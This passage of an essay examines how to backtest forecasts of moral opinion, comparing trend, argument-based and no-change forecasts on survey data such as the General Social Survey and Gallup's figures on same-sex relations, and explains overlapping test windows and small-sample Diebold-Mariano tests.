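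A second comparison holds the target months fixed at November 2020 to April 2021. Teams that entered both tournaments had an error of 2.54 with their May forecasts and 1.99 with their autumn forecasts. The Forecasting Collaborative attributes the improvement to new information rather than to the shorter distance in time. But if a tester measures the horizon from the latest information a forecaster absorbed, newer information is the same thing as a shorter horizon.

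### Forecasts one survey wave ahead

Opinion is often stable even over gaps longer than the several years between waves of international surveys. Saha and colleagues matched the oldest and newest available answers to the same question in the same country, giving 10,360 pairs from surveys between 1985 and 2022. They measured each change by how far along the answer scale people would have to move, on average, to turn the old spread of answers into the new one. In 8,142 pairs, or 79%, that distance was less than a tenth of the scale.

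Pairs in this 79% can still be forecastable. On a yes-or-no question, a tenth of the scale is ten points, and a change of that size over twenty years is a drift of 0.5 points a year, enough for a crossover at 1.2 years. The 2,607 pairs that moved by 0.03 or less are harder to forecast, because Saha and colleagues accept samples as small as 500, and chance alone often produces a 3-point difference between two samples of that size.

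A predictor can also fail by forecasting change where there was none. The six language models that Saha and colleagues tested predicted noticeable change in 30–36% of the stable pairs. Where opinion had moved, they tended to predict too small a change, and they fell further short when the real change was larger. A backtest that includes only questions on which opinion is known to have changed would miss the false predictions of change.

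In *Beyond Static Snapshots*, Pi, Miao and colleagues (2026) tried to forecast one wave of the World Values Survey from the one before. They grouped respondents by sex, age, education and income, and predicted the answers that 28 groups in China gave in 2018 and 23 groups in the United States gave in 2017. They trained language models on the change between the two previous waves, then supplied each group's last answer and, in the full version, an analysis of relevant news events. On American questions that appeared in all three waves, their best model scored 80 out of 100. The same model without training, past answers or events scored 54.

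Pi and colleagues report no score for repeating the last answer, so readers can't calculate skill against "no change" from their results. The strong versions received the last answer as input but the weak baseline did not, so copying that answer could account for much of the gain.

Pi and colleagues score only the most common answer in each group, so copying the previous wave's answer would probably do well. Saha and colleagues found that the most common answer stayed the same in 68% of the pairs where opinion had shifted and in 91.5% of the stable pairs. Repeating the old answer would have been right in about 74% of their pairs overall. The event-based models that Pi and colleagues trained matched the majority answer on 72–83% of the single-choice questions that appeared in all three waves. The two studies cover different questions, groups and time gaps, so the figures are only loosely comparable,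 but they are too close to assume that the models beat "no change".

The stated horizon of six years is also doubtful. The language models came out years after the target wave, and their training data may include its results. The news events also run up to 2016 for the United States and 2017 for China, so even a model with no later training data would have had an effective horizon of about a year.

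Finally, some of the groups are tiny. Pi and colleagues identify young American women with mid-level education and high income as the group whose values changed most, but the 2011 wave included seven of them and the 2017 wave eighteen. With seven people, the standard error of a share near 50% is 19 percentage points, so much of that group's apparent change could be chance.

### What a short test can still find

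A two-year test is nearly useless for ranking sensible predictors, because it can barely separate a good trend forecast from "no change". With a drift of 0.5, the trend forecast's advantage at two years averages 0.3 squared points, while the difference in a single window typically varies by nearly 6. A tester would need about 1,400 independent windows for the average advantage to reach twice its standard error.

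Detecting a bad predictor takes far less data than showing that a good one beats "no change". Under the worked values, the persistence forecast typically misses by less than 3 points at two years, so a predictor that regularly misses by 10 has a serious flaw. It may have the direction of change reversed, confuse two versions of a question, or expect dramatic change everywhere. These would be errors at longer horizons too, and a tester can find them with one new round of a survey.

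Short tests are also good at exposing false confidence. Suppose a predictor attaches a 90% interval of plus or minus 2 points to each two-year forecast. Shocks and survey error alone give the outcome a standard deviation of about 2.5 points, so even with perfectly centred forecasts only 57% of results would fall inside the interval. On 60 questions, that is about 34 results instead of the expected 54. Because the questions share one survey round, a national event or a change of method could move many of them together, so the tester should repeat the check on another round before concluding that the predictor is overconfident.

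The 90% interval in GPT-4o's 2024 forecast on same-sex relations would have looked suspiciously narrow even before the result came out. It was plus or minus 3 points at a stated horizon of three years. With the worked values, even a forecaster who knew the drift exactly would have needed plus or minus 4.5 points.

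## How error and skill change at longer horizons

A forecast usually gets less accurate as the horizon grows, but its skill relative to a persistence forecast, which assumes no change, can still rise. This happens whenever the persistence forecast's error grows faster than the predictor's.

The worked example from the previous section, with a drift of 0.5 points a year and twenty years of past data, shows how differently the two can behave:

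| Horizon (years) | Persistence MSE | Trend MSE | Trend skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.5 | 7.2 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 39.5 | 22.9 | 0.42 |
| 30 | 259.5 | 96.4 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 2,604.5 | 739.5 | 0.72 |

As the horizon lengthens, the trend forecast's typical error grows from 2.7 points to 27, but its skill rises from almost nothing to 0.72. The persistence forecast assumes no drift, so its squared error soon grows with the square of the horizon. The trend forecast's squared error eventually does too, because the error in its estimated drift accumulates each year. But that error is typically 0.25 points a year, half the actual drift, so the trend forecast's squared error approaches a quarter of the persistence forecast's, and skill levels off at about 0.75.

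Error and skill are easy to confuse. Strimling and colleagues argue that their theory should forecast opinion "with greater accuracy" over long spans than over short ones. Their own backtest supports this for skill, which rose from 0.26 at two years to 0.56 at eight, but not for error. The MSE of the forecast built on their theory rose from 6.4 to 19.9 over the same horizons. Anyone who plans to act on a forecast needs to know its error, while skill shows whether the predictor has learned anything.

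### A backtest on 63 moral opinions

The backtest compares three forecasts of the 2018 General Social Survey, including the persistence and trend forecasts, made from origins in 2016, 2014, 2012 and 2010. Strimling and colleagues grouped the answers to each question into agreement and disagreement, regardless of strength, and left out neutral answers.

The third forecast is based on the arguments for an opinion, not on how fast the opinion has moved. Participants see a moral question, such as whether they favour the death penalty for murder, and a list of general arguments, such as that someone is denied their rights. They tick the arguments that justify their own view, and then the ones they expect the other side to use. An opinion's "argument advantage" is the share of participants who ticked an argument in its favour minus the share who ticked it for the opposite view, averaged over arguments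 about harm, fairness and liberty. Arguments about authority or purity don't count, because in earlier studies only conservatives found them relevant.

The score runs from −1 to 1, and a straight line converts it into a drift on the logit scale:

drift = α + β × argument advantage.

At each origin, Strimling and colleagues fitted α and β across all 63 opinions at once. The slope β came out at 0.22 or 0.23 every time, so the link between arguments and speed of change looked much the same from 2010 as from 2016. These are the results, with skill calculated from the published errors:

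| Horizon (years) | Persistence MSE | Trend MSE | Argument MSE | Trend skill | Argument skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.6 | 6.5 | 6.4 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 22.9 | 18.3 | 15.5 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| 6 | 44.7 | 27.8 | 25.1 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 44.9 | 27.8 | 19.9 | 0.38 | 0.56 |

The trend forecast did much better at two years than the 0.04 in the worked example, mainly because these opinions were moving fast. With the earlier values for shocks and survey error, persistence errors this large would require a typical drift of 0.7 to 1 point a year, two to three times Rosenfeld's mean. Pooling the questions also favours the trend forecast, because a few fast-moving opinions contribute most of the squared error and a trend helps most on those.

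Error did not grow steadily with the horizon. The persistence forecast did about as badly from 2012 as from 2010, and the argument-based forecast did worse from 2012, although 2012 is two years closer to the target. The 2012 survey results, which every forecast from that year started from, were probably unusually far from the long-run trend because of survey error or a temporary event. With only one target year, a single unusual survey round can distort how error appears to change with the horizon.

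At two years the argument-based and trend forecasts were equally accurate. At eight years the argument-based forecast's MSE was 7.9 lower (95% interval 4.3 to 11.1). A growing gap makes sense because each trend is fitted to one noisy series and the forecast multiplies any error in its slope by the horizon, whereas α and β are estimated from 63 series together. The interval covers only sampling error in the 2018 survey, not the larger uncertainty about whether another target year would have given the same pattern.

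### When the argument scores were collected

A forecaster in 2010 could not have made the argument-based forecast. Strimling and colleagues take the scores from a study published in 2021 and do not say when its participants answered. The theory dates from a 2015 paper, which appeared after three of the four forecast origins. Under the rule for effective horizons, the latest information in the forecast may date from after the target.

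It would not matter when an opinion's argument advantage was measured if the advantage never changed. Men and women, young and old, and even supporters and opponents of an opinion give it nearly the same score, which is some reason to think the advantage is stable. But these comparisons are between people at one time, so they don't show whether the score changes over time. If a campaign persuaded the public to see same-sex marriage as a matter of fairness, and support rose as a result, a score collected afterwards would partly reflect the change it is supposed to predict. That would make the forecast look better at the horizons with the most change.

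The trend column doesn't have this problem, since each drift was calculated only from data up to the origin. This safer evidence still shows more skill at six and eight years (0.38) than at two and four (0.24 and 0.20). The argument column is better treated as an upper limit on skill.

### The registered forecast for 2021

The forecast that Strimling and colleagues registered for 2021 was a cleaner test. On 60 opinions, the argument-based forecast had an MSE of 29.7, a skill of 0.09, whereas the 2018 backtest would have suggested a skill of about 0.3 at three years. The forecast met their preset criterion of beating persistence, but the trend forecast did exactly as well, so the arguments added nothing to a simple extrapolation.

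They then sorted the questions into themes and dropped four themes that they connected with the murder of George Floyd and the attack on the US Capitol: free speech for militarists, free speech for racists, police violence, and society's treatment of African Americans. On the remaining 46 questions, the MSE was 15.7 for the argument-based forecast (a skill of 0.26), 18.3 for the trend (a skill of 0.14), and 21.3 for persistence. The argument-based forecast got the direction of change right for 76% of these questions, compared with 68% of all 60.

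This second analysis was not registered. The four themes it dropped also had the largest persistence errors, apart from single questions, so dropping them was bound to reduce every MSE. The published averages imply that on the 14 dropped questions the argument-based forecast had an MSE of about 76, worse than the 70 for persistence. The second analysis's better figures are reasonable evidence that arguments move opinion in the expected direction when nothing dramatic intervenes. But 0.09 is the right figure for judging forecasts, because nobody in 2018 could have known which questions to leave out.

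Strimling and colleagues expected the argument-based forecast to beat the trend detectably from 2022 onwards. They published forecasts for every second year to 2030, and the survey's 2022 and 2024 results have since come out. Scoring the forecasts against those results would add registered tests at horizons of four and six years, for which the 2018 backtest has only retrospective tests.

### Why skill can fall again

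In the first table skill never falls, because the model assumes that the drift stays the same for a century. Suppose instead that the drift itself wanders, changing each year by a random amount with mean zero and variance q². A change in the drift next year affects every year after it, so the effect builds up quickly. Over h years it adds about

q²h³/3

to the squared error of both forecasts. The trend forecast has a further problem. It uses the average drift of the past n years, which may no longer be the drift at the origin, and this staleness adds about

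q²h²n/3.

With q = 0.1, the drift typically moves by about 0.45 points a year over twenty years, so a drift of 0.5 today could plausibly have been close to zero when the training data began. If the drift at the origin is 0.5 and the other values stay as before, the results are:

| Horizon (years) | Persistence MSE | Trend MSE | Skill, wandering drift | Skill, constant drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
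| 2 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 42.8 | 32.9 | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| 30 | 349.5 | 246.4 | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 5,937.8 | 4,739.5 | 0.20 | 0.72 |

Skill now peaks at about 0.30, at a horizon of roughly 25 years, and then declines. The trend forecast's advantage grows with the square of the horizon, but the error that both forecasts share grows with the cube and eventually swamps it. Skill then shrinks towards zero without becoming negative. (The last row is only good for its shape. An MSE of 5,938 means a typical miss of 77 points, which is hardly possible for a share that must stay between 0 and 100%.)

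The horizon at which the trend forecast starts to beat "no change" is sensitive to q. It rises from 1.2 years to 1.8 when q is 0.1, and when q is above about 0.17, the trend forecast never beats "no change".

The drift in real survey questions may well change more than that. By the General Social Survey's raw counts, the share of Americans who call same-sex relations "not wrong at all" rose by 0.09 points a year from 1973 to 1990 and by 1.56 points a year from 1990 to 2018, a difference of about 1.5 points a year. With q = 0.1 and the worked example's shocks and survey error, the drifts measured over two such periods would typically differ by about half a point a year. Splitting the series at 1990 exaggerates the contrast, because we already know that opinion turned around then, but a q of 0.1 still looks low for this question.

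The 2018 backtest can't show whether skill eventually falls, because it stops at eight years. Skill should still be rising at that horizon if the drift is constant or varies only mildly over time.

### The fall in acceptance after 2022

The same question offers a harder test, because opinion has since changed direction again. According to Gallup (2025), the share of Americans who call gay or lesbian relations morally acceptable peaked at 71% in 2022 and was 64% in each of the next three years. Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026) reports 62%, the lowest since 2016.

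Here is how forecasts for 2026 would have done from five origins, with the drift always measured from 2001:

| Origin | Horizon (years) | Share at origin (%) | Trend forecast (%) | Trend forecast's miss | Persistence forecast's miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 20 | 44 | 60.0 | 2.0 | 18 |
| 2010 | 16 | 52 | 73.3 | 11.3 | 10 |
| 2014 | 12 | 58 | 74.6 | 12.6 | 4 |
| 2018 | 8 | 67 | 79.7 | 17.7 | 5 |
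| 2022 | 4 | 71 | 76.9 | 14.9 | 9 |

The pattern does not depend on these five years. The trend forecast beats persistence from every origin between 2005 and 2009 and loses from every origin between 2010 and 2025. A turn in opinion increases the error of trend forecasts most when they are made in the years just before it. A trend forecast made in 2006 also covers the long rise, which persistence missed entirely, so it beats persistence by a wide margin despite missing the turn.

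The figure for 2006 is partly luck, because its drift of 0.8 points a year was estimated from only five years of polls and was about half the rate that followed. Gallup also changed its wording in the 2000s, from "homosexual behavior" to "homosexual relations" and then to "gay or lesbian relations". All five forecasts are scored against the same outcome, so they provide much less evidence than five independent tests would.

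### Two four-year forecasts of the same attitudes

Researchers at Project Implicit, a website where volunteers take tests of their attitudes to social groups, have forecasts from both before and after the turn. *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes* (Charlesworth and Banaji, 2022) scores the researchers' forecasts for 2017–2020, which used data from 2007–2016. *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes V* (Charlesworth, Doyle and Banaji, 2026) does the same for forecasts for 2021–2024, which used data up to 2020. Both sets of forecasts came from ARIMA models, which forecast a series from its own past values, past shocks and any steady drift.

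On sexuality, volunteers stated how strongly they preferred straight people to gay people, on a scale from −3 to +3. The forecast fall of 0.02 for 2017–2020 was in the right direction but much too small, as the preference fell by 0.12. The forecast for 2021–2024 was in the wrong direction. It was a further fall from 0.12 to −0.01, past neutrality, but the preference rose slightly, staying at about 0.08.

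The later forecast had the lower root mean squared error, though, at 0.08 against 0.12 for the earlier one, because the attitude moved less. That also would have made "no change" much harder to beat. Judging by the start and end of each trend line, a "no change" forecast would have missed by about 0.12 at the end of 2020 and by 0.01 at the end of 2024. So the same kind of model, at the same horizon and on the same attitude, went from slightly better than "no change" to much worse, while its error fell.

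This is not visible in the published scores. Both papers use the mean absolute scaled error, which, like the Forecasting Collaborative's scores, compares a forecast's errors over the whole period with one-step changes. A score above 1 therefore does not show that a forecast did worse than predicting no change over the four years. The forecasts scored above 1 on nine of the 12 attitudes in 2017–2020, when trends held, and on only six in 2021–2024, when the trends reversed.

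### Noise, survey method or a real change

When Gallup's figure dropped in 2023, there were good reasons to expect a rebound. The 2022 figure was a record, and record highs in a noisy series tend to be partly due to chance. Younger Americans, who are more accepting, were still replacing older ones. Gallup's margin of error is also 4 points for a sample of about 1,000, which makes the standard error of a year-to-year change about 2.9 points. The yearly changes from 2001 to 2022 varied around their average by the same amount, so sampling error could account for nearly all of that variation.

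The 2023 drop was still unusual: it was 8.5 points below the average yearly change, or nearly three standard errors. A drop that size could occur by chance once in a couple of decades of polls. But chance errors don't carry over from one sample to the next, so a chance drop would probably have been followed by a rebound, and none came. The average for 2023–2026 is 63.5%, compared with 70% for 2021 and 2022, a gap of more than three and a half standard errors. Comparing against the peak years exaggerates the gap, but a series that had only stopped rising would still be unlikely to produce four results this low in a row.

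The General Social Survey shows a similar fall. The share answering "not wrong at all" dropped from 61.2% in 2022 to 54.7% in 2024, the figure from Ghenis that GPT-4o missed badly. Both rounds combined web and face-to-face interviews, and NORC's *America's Social Mirror* (2025) reports that the 2022 experiment found equivalent estimates whichever method people were offered first. But the 2024 round had new weights and an additional sample of Black, Hispanic and Asian American respondents, so the size of the fall is less certain than its direction.

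Changes to the General Social Survey can't explain a fall at Gallup, which has kept the same question wording since 2009 and interviewed by telephone in 2025. An unlucky sample doesn't fit Gallup's 2023 results very well either, because support for legal same-sex marriage stayed at 71% in the same interviews, and an unusually conservative sample should have lowered both figures. Support for marriage declined later and more slowly, to 65% in 2026. Catholic News Agency's *Survey* reports that a far larger survey by the Public Religion Research Institute, with more than 22,000 people, found a slip from 69% to 67% between 2022 and 2023.

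Party differences also suggest a real change. Gallup finds that moral acceptance fell by 21 points among Republicans and 8 among independents between 2022 and 2026, and hardly moved among Democrats. People changing parties could explain some of this, but would not lower the national figure. Charlesworth and colleagues find the same split between conservatives and liberals in a sample too large for sampling error to matter, though its members are volunteers and may differ from the public.

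*Have Young Americans Turned Against Gay Rights?* (Cox, Grace and Shields, 2026) calls the shift a "recalibration", not a collapse in support. It suggests that many people now see gay and lesbian Americans as well represented and feel less need for further action. The share who say the country should do more for gay and lesbian equality fell from 50% in 2020 to 39% in 2025. This explanation may account for some of the decline in support on policy. It is less convincing for moral acceptance, since a person who thinks equality has gone far enough has no obvious reason to start calling same-sex relations wrong.

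The reversal looks real, at perhaps five to seven points, though noise seems to have made the 2023 drop look more sudden than it was. Its effect on a forecast for 2040 depends on whether it was a single shock or a change in the drift. After a single shock, the old drift may resume from a lower level, and long-range trend forecasts will be too high by a roughly constant amount. If the drift has turned negative, their errors will keep growing. The four years of nearly flat results after the drop fit a shock slightly better than a negative drift, but they also fit a drift of about zero.

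### How fast generational replacement works

The argument that younger generations would soon raise the figure again was right about the direction of change but wrong about its speed. In Gallup's 2025 poll, 76% of adults under 35 called gay or lesbian relations morally acceptable, against 57% of those aged 55 and over. If adulthood lasts about sixty years, about one adult in sixty is replaced each year. If new adults are 19 points more accepting than those they replace, the national share would rise by 19/60, or about 0.3 points a year.

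Over four years, generational replacement would add 1.3 points, well within the margin of error of one poll. At that rate, it would take 28 years to make up the nine points lost between 2022 and 2026. The people entering and leaving adulthood probably differ by more than these two broad age groups do, but even if the gap were twice as large, the recovery would take 14 years. Replacement is therefore a poor basis for forecasting the next survey but a much better one for forecasting twenty or thirty years ahead.

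Generational replacement also explains only part of the earlier rise, which ran at about 1.5 points a year. The rest must have come from people changing their minds, and they can change them back. *Sexual morality* separates the two effects in the General Social Survey. It finds that each new generation is still less opposed to same-sex relations than the one before, but that a shift shared by all generations has pushed opposition up since 2020. It describes the overall rise in opposition as small, but it smooths the series. It also counts only "always wrong" and "almost always wrong" as opposition, so it would miss people who moved from "not wrong at all" to "wrong only sometimes".

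Researchers disagree about how long a change of mind lasts. Kiley (2021), in *Three Papers on Culture, Time, and Attitudes*, used repeated surveys of the same people and found that individual attitudes often shift in the short term but are stable on average in the long term. If so, most lasting change has to come from new generations. Jansson and Strimling (2025), in *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, reply that moral opinion has changed too fast for that. In their experiment, 375 people gave their views on nine issues before and after reading short arguments. Appeals to harm and fairness could move both liberals and conservatives, while appeals to loyalty, authority or purity worked only on conservatives, which supports the theory behind the argument-based forecasts. But an immediate response to an argument may fade, as Kiley's findings would suggest. The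 speed of the rise from 2001 to 2022 is better evidence for Jansson and Strimling's view, at least on this question.

A forecast based on replacement also depends on the young staying ahead. Charlesworth and colleagues found that younger volunteers moved furthest towards anti-gay bias between 2021 and 2024. The gap between younger and older volunteers narrowed by about a third, from 0.41 to 0.28 on the −3 to +3 scale. Cox and colleagues dispute that the young have turned against gay rights. They cite a report that men born in the 2000s hold much the same views on same-sex marriage as men born in the 1980s, and that both differ from older men. Even if they are right, replacement would produce change more slowly once the oldest generations were gone, because each new group of adults would resemble their parents' generation. A tester who extends today's rate of change from replacement for fifty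 years would then overestimate the change, even if nobody changed their mind.

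## Counting the test windows at each horizon

A thirty-year backtest could check whether generational replacement is a good basis for long-range forecasts, but few surveys have run long enough to allow one. At longer horizons, fewer windows fit into a series, and those windows overlap more. A tester can calculate both effects before running the backtest.

### How many windows fit

The number of test windows, M, depends on the length of the series (T), the minimum training length (R), the horizon (h) and the spacing between origins (d), all in years. The first origin comes R years after the series begins and the last comes h years before it ends, so

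M = (T − R − h) / d + 1, rounded down.

Take an idealised General Social Survey with a round every second year from 1972 to 2024, and reserve the first 20 years for training. The first origin is then 1992. At a horizon of two years the last origin is 2022, which gives 16 windows. At 16 years the last origin is 2008, which gives nine. At 30 years only 1992 and 1994 will do. (The real survey's rounds were less regular, so real horizons come out slightly uneven.)

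Cutting the training period to ten years would raise the number of test windows at the eight-year horizon from 13 to 18. But with the shocks and survey error in the earlier example, the typical error in the estimated drift would grow from 0.25 to 0.38 points a year, so the test would score more forecasts from a worse predictor. Economists face the same trade-off, and Clark and McCracken (2011) write in *Advances in Forecast Evaluation* that the literature offers little guidance on the best split between training and testing.

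### Why overlapping windows repeat information

At a horizon of eight years, the origins 1992 and 1994 give windows that end in 2000 and 2002 and share six years. If an event in 1997 moved opinion and the predictor missed the change, the miss counts in both windows.

We can calculate the size of this effect if opinion follows a random walk. At a horizon of k survey rounds (k = 4 for eight years), each forecast error is the sum of k independent shocks. Two windows that start j rounds apart share k − j of those shocks, so their errors correlate at 1 − j/k. If the errors are normally distributed around zero, their squares correlate at (1 − j/k)². For the eight-year windows starting in 1992 and 1994, the errors correlate at 0.75 and their squares at 0.56.

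The **effective number of windows** is the number of independent windows that would pin down the average squared error equally well:

effective number = M / [1 + 2 Σ (1 − j/M)(1 − j/k)²].

The sum runs over j from 1 to the smaller of k − 1 and M − 1. At the eight-year horizon it is 0.519 + 0.212 + 0.048 = 0.779, so the 13 windows count as 13 / 2.56, or 5.1.

| Horizon (years) | Windows, M | Windows that fit end to end | Effective number |
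|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | 15 | 8 | 10.2 |
| 6 | 14 | 5 | 6.9 |
| 8 | 13 | 4 | 5.1 |
| 10 | 12 | 3 | 3.9 |
| 16 | 9 | 2 | 2.1 |
| 30 | 2 | 1 | 1.1 |

The two windows at 30 years share 28 years, so they are almost the same test. Even at eight years, where four windows fit end to end, using every possible origin adds only about one more window's worth of information. Using every origin is still worthwhile because the result then doesn't depend on which year the tester started from. More frequent surveys would not help much. With a round every year, the number of eight-year windows would rise from 13 to 25, but the effective number of windows would stay at about 5.

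These figures apply to the average squared error of one forecast, but skill compares two. When a trend forecast and a persistence forecast start from the same survey, the difference between their squared errors changes linearly with the persistence forecast's error, as long as the estimated drift stays the same. The correlation between windows is therefore 1 − j/k rather than its square, and the effective number of windows drops to 3.6 at eight years and 1.6 at sixteen.

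Survey error has the opposite effect, because overlapping windows start and end with different surveys. With the earlier values for shocks and survey error, the two adjustments nearly cancel, leaving 5.4 effective windows at eight years and 1.9 at sixteen. So the table's counts are roughly right for skill too at those horizons.

### Why many questions do not make up for few dates

A survey with few dates may still have dozens of moral questions, and it is tempting to count each one as a separate test. If the squared errors on n questions correlate at r on average, they are worth

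n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

independent questions. For 63 questions and a correlation of 0.2, that is 63 / 13.4, or about 5. A thousand questions would also count as about 5, because the formula can never exceed 1/r.

The 0.2 is only an illustration. With a correlation of 0.05, the 63 questions would count as 15. But some correlation is almost certain, because the questions share respondents, survey methods and national events. Several may also be close variants of one another, like the General Social Survey's items on different reasons for an abortion.

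With only one target date, as in the 2018 backtest by Strimling and colleagues, the tester cannot measure this correlation. A shock that raises every question's error by the same amount raises the average error but not the spread between questions, so a standard error calculated from that spread leaves out the uncertainty from shared shocks. With 63 questions and a true correlation of 0.2, the calculated standard error would be about a quarter of the right size.

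Adding more questions helps reduce errors specific to individual questions, but the error that questions share averages out only over more dates or over places the shock did not reach.

### When more countries help

The same formula applies to countries. Results from 30 countries count as 7.7 independent results if their correlation is 0.1, and only 1.9 if it is 0.5.

Adding countries helps most where opinion moves for local reasons, such as a court ruling, a church scandal or a change of government, and where separate organisations run the surveys. It helps much less when a pandemic or an international movement affects all the countries within the same window, or when a shared questionnaire changes everywhere at once. Neighbouring countries with similar religion and media probably add less than the same number of dissimilar countries would.

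Countries also tend to add less independent information at long horizons, where dates are scarcest. Suppose half the variance of each year's shocks is common to all countries, while every survey has its own random error. At two years, survey error makes up most of the total variance, so with the earlier values, forecast errors in any two countries would correlate at only 0.15, and 30 countries would count as 5.5 independent ones. At sixteen years, the shared shocks have accumulated and survey error makes up a smaller share. The correlation rises to 0.39, and the same 30 countries count as 2.4.

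### The Diebold-Mariano test

Once the windows are scored, the tester needs to know whether the predictor's lower average error could be luck. Forecasters usually answer this with a test introduced by Diebold and Mariano (1995), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy*. For each window, the tester subtracts the predictor's squared error from the persistence forecast's. Call the result D. The test asks how likely an average D this far from zero would be if the two forecasts were equally accurate in the long run:

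DM = (average of D) / √(V/M), where V = γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + γ₂ + … + γₖ₋₁).

Here γ₀ is the variance of D, and γⱼ is its autocovariance at j rounds, which measures how much windows j rounds apart tend to deviate from the average in the same direction. The γⱼ terms correct for overlap, and they stop at k − 1 because windows further apart share no years. In a large sample, a DM above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

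In small samples this test finds differences too often. Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold (1997), in *Testing the equality of prediction mean squared errors*, proposed the usual remedy, which is to multiply DM by

√[(M + 1 − 2k + k(k − 1)/M) / M]

and compare the result with Student's t distribution with M − 1 degrees of freedom. When windows don't overlap, this is the same as an ordinary t-test on the values of D.

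For example, the four end-to-end windows on same-sex relations between 2006 and 2022 give D values of 43.7, 34.7, 41.1 and 20.8, with an average of 35.1. DM is 7.9, and the correction reduces it to 6.9. With three degrees of freedom, the 5% threshold is 3.18, and the trend forecast's advantage is significant even at the 1% level.

That verdict is unreliable because all four windows come from one long rise in acceptance. D was about −42 in the window from 1980 to 1990, and the sample includes no period like that one. A correction for sample size can't make up for that omission.

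"Equally accurate" can also mean two things. Clark and McCracken distinguish a test of whether a model would forecast better with unlimited training data from a test of whether it forecasts better with the data it has. In the earlier worked example, an attitude drifting at 0.2 points a year has a real trend, but with twenty years of data the persistence forecast is still more accurate. Someone choosing a predictor to use now needs the second test.

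### Where the corrections for overlap break down

The overlap correction fails when the horizon is a large share of the sample, because the tester has to estimate many autocovariances from few windows. In the idealised survey, a horizon of 16 years gives k = 8 and M = 9. Nearly all the terms in V then cancel, leaving a value that depends only on the first and last windows. If both are on the same side of the average, V is negative and the test statistic can't be computed. At 18 years, V is exactly zero whatever the data, because deviations from an average always add up to zero.

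The small-sample correction gives some warning of this because it shrinks the DM statistic more at longer horizons, multiplying it by 0.97 at two years, 0.73 at eight and 0.16 at sixteen. At thirty years, where k exceeds M, the formula gives a multiplier of 6.2, which would make the result look stronger.

This problem is also common in economics. In *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017) simulated 10,000 samples for each combination of horizon and sample size. At a horizon of six steps, the estimated long-run variance was negative in about 20% of samples with 16 forecasts and over 40% of samples with eight.

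Diebold and Mariano suggested treating a negative V as zero, which makes DM infinite, so the test always finds a difference. Harvey and colleagues show that this can produce false positives in almost half of samples, when the intended rate is 10%. Treating a negative V as "no difference found" keeps the false positive rate to about 16% at worst, but the test then misses more real differences.

Other popular corrections, of which Newey-West is the best known, keep V positive by giving less weight to windows further apart. In one set of simulations by Clark and McCracken, with 20 forecasts made eight steps ahead, a test that should have had 10% false positives had 27% with Newey-West, and 22% and 32% with two alternatives. With 80 forecasts, all three rates fell to about 14%, but 80 rounds of a survey run every two years would take 160 years.

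### Better tests for small samples

The most useful replacement estimates V from the slow swings in D. Coroneo and Iacone (2020), in *Comparing predictive accuracy in small samples using fixed-smoothing asymptotics*, measure how strongly D follows waves that complete one cycle over the sample, two cycles, and so on up to m cycles. The average of these measurements is an estimate of V that can't be negative. The estimate is imprecise because it averages so few numbers, so the test uses a t distribution with 2m degrees of freedom to allow for this. A smaller m gives fewer false positives but makes real differences harder to detect.

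Harvey and colleagues tested this version alongside the others and recommend it for any horizon longer than one step. Its false positive rate mostly stayed close to the intended 10%. For m, they suggest the cube root of the number of forecasts, rounded down, or the fourth root when there are only about eight forecasts and the horizon is long. For the 13 windows at eight years, m is 2, which gives four degrees of freedom and a 5% threshold of 2.78. An ordinary t-test on five independent results has the same threshold, which is consistent with the effective number of 5.1. For the nine windows at sixteen years, the cautious choice is m = 1, which raises the threshold to 4.30.

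The choice of test can change the conclusion. Coroneo and Iacone compared the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters with a no-change forecast, using 44 quarterly results. For economic growth one year ahead, the standard test gave a statistic of 2.09, which looks significant at the 5% level. The version of the test based on slow swings gave 1.54, which is not significant even at 10%. They conclude that part of the professionals' apparent advantage was spurious.

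A reliable test may still have little chance of finding a real advantage. To give their tests roughly equal power at every sample size, Harvey and colleagues had to make one forecast's mean squared error 2 times the other's with 64 forecasts, 3 times with 32, 7 times with 16 and 12 times with 8. Those ratios correspond to skills of 0.50, 0.67, 0.86 and 0.92. Their two simulated forecasts made unrelated errors, whereas a predictor and a persistence forecast scored on the same survey tend to make similar errors, so a backtest of moral change may have somewhat more power. Even so, a test with a dozen windows would usually miss a modest skill such as 0.3.

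A weak benchmark can make the test even less reliable. In a later paper, *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence*, Coroneo and Iacone (2024) show that naive forecasts often miss in the same direction for long stretches, which makes D strongly autocorrelated. The test then loses power, and it can be harder to show that a good forecast beats a poor one than that it beats one nearly as good. When the autocorrelation is stronger still, the test starts to find differences that don't exist. A persistence forecast of an opinion that rises for thirty years has this kind of error, so at long horizons neither a significant nor an insignificant result provides much evidence.

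Harvey, Leybourne and Zu (2024) adjust the test for cases in which relative accuracy varies over time, so that changes in the average of D do not inflate the estimate of V. Demetrescu, Hanck and Hoga (2026), in *A robust test for equal predictive accuracy*, look for short spells in which one forecast was better, even if the two are equally accurate on average. They find that professional forecasters in the United States beat no-change forecasts mainly in recessions. The accuracy of trend forecasts of moral opinion can be just as uneven, but a series with 13 overlapping windows is too short for this method, which compares averages over short stretches of a much longer sample.

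### The longest horizon that can support a claim

A simple calculation suggests a minimum of five independent windows. If a predictor has no real advantage and an even chance of beating the persistence forecast in each window, it will win all of four windows with probability 1/16, or about 6%, and all of five with probability 1/32, or about 3%. A perfect record over fewer than five windows therefore fails the usual 5% standard. The Diebold-Mariano test can reach significance with fewer windows because it also uses the size of each win, but it requires D to be roughly normally distributed, and four values are too few to check that.

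A workable rule is therefore to claim skill only at horizons with at least five effective windows, counted by date rather than by question. For regularly spaced surveys, this means the horizon should be at most about a quarter of the time between the first origin and the last target date.

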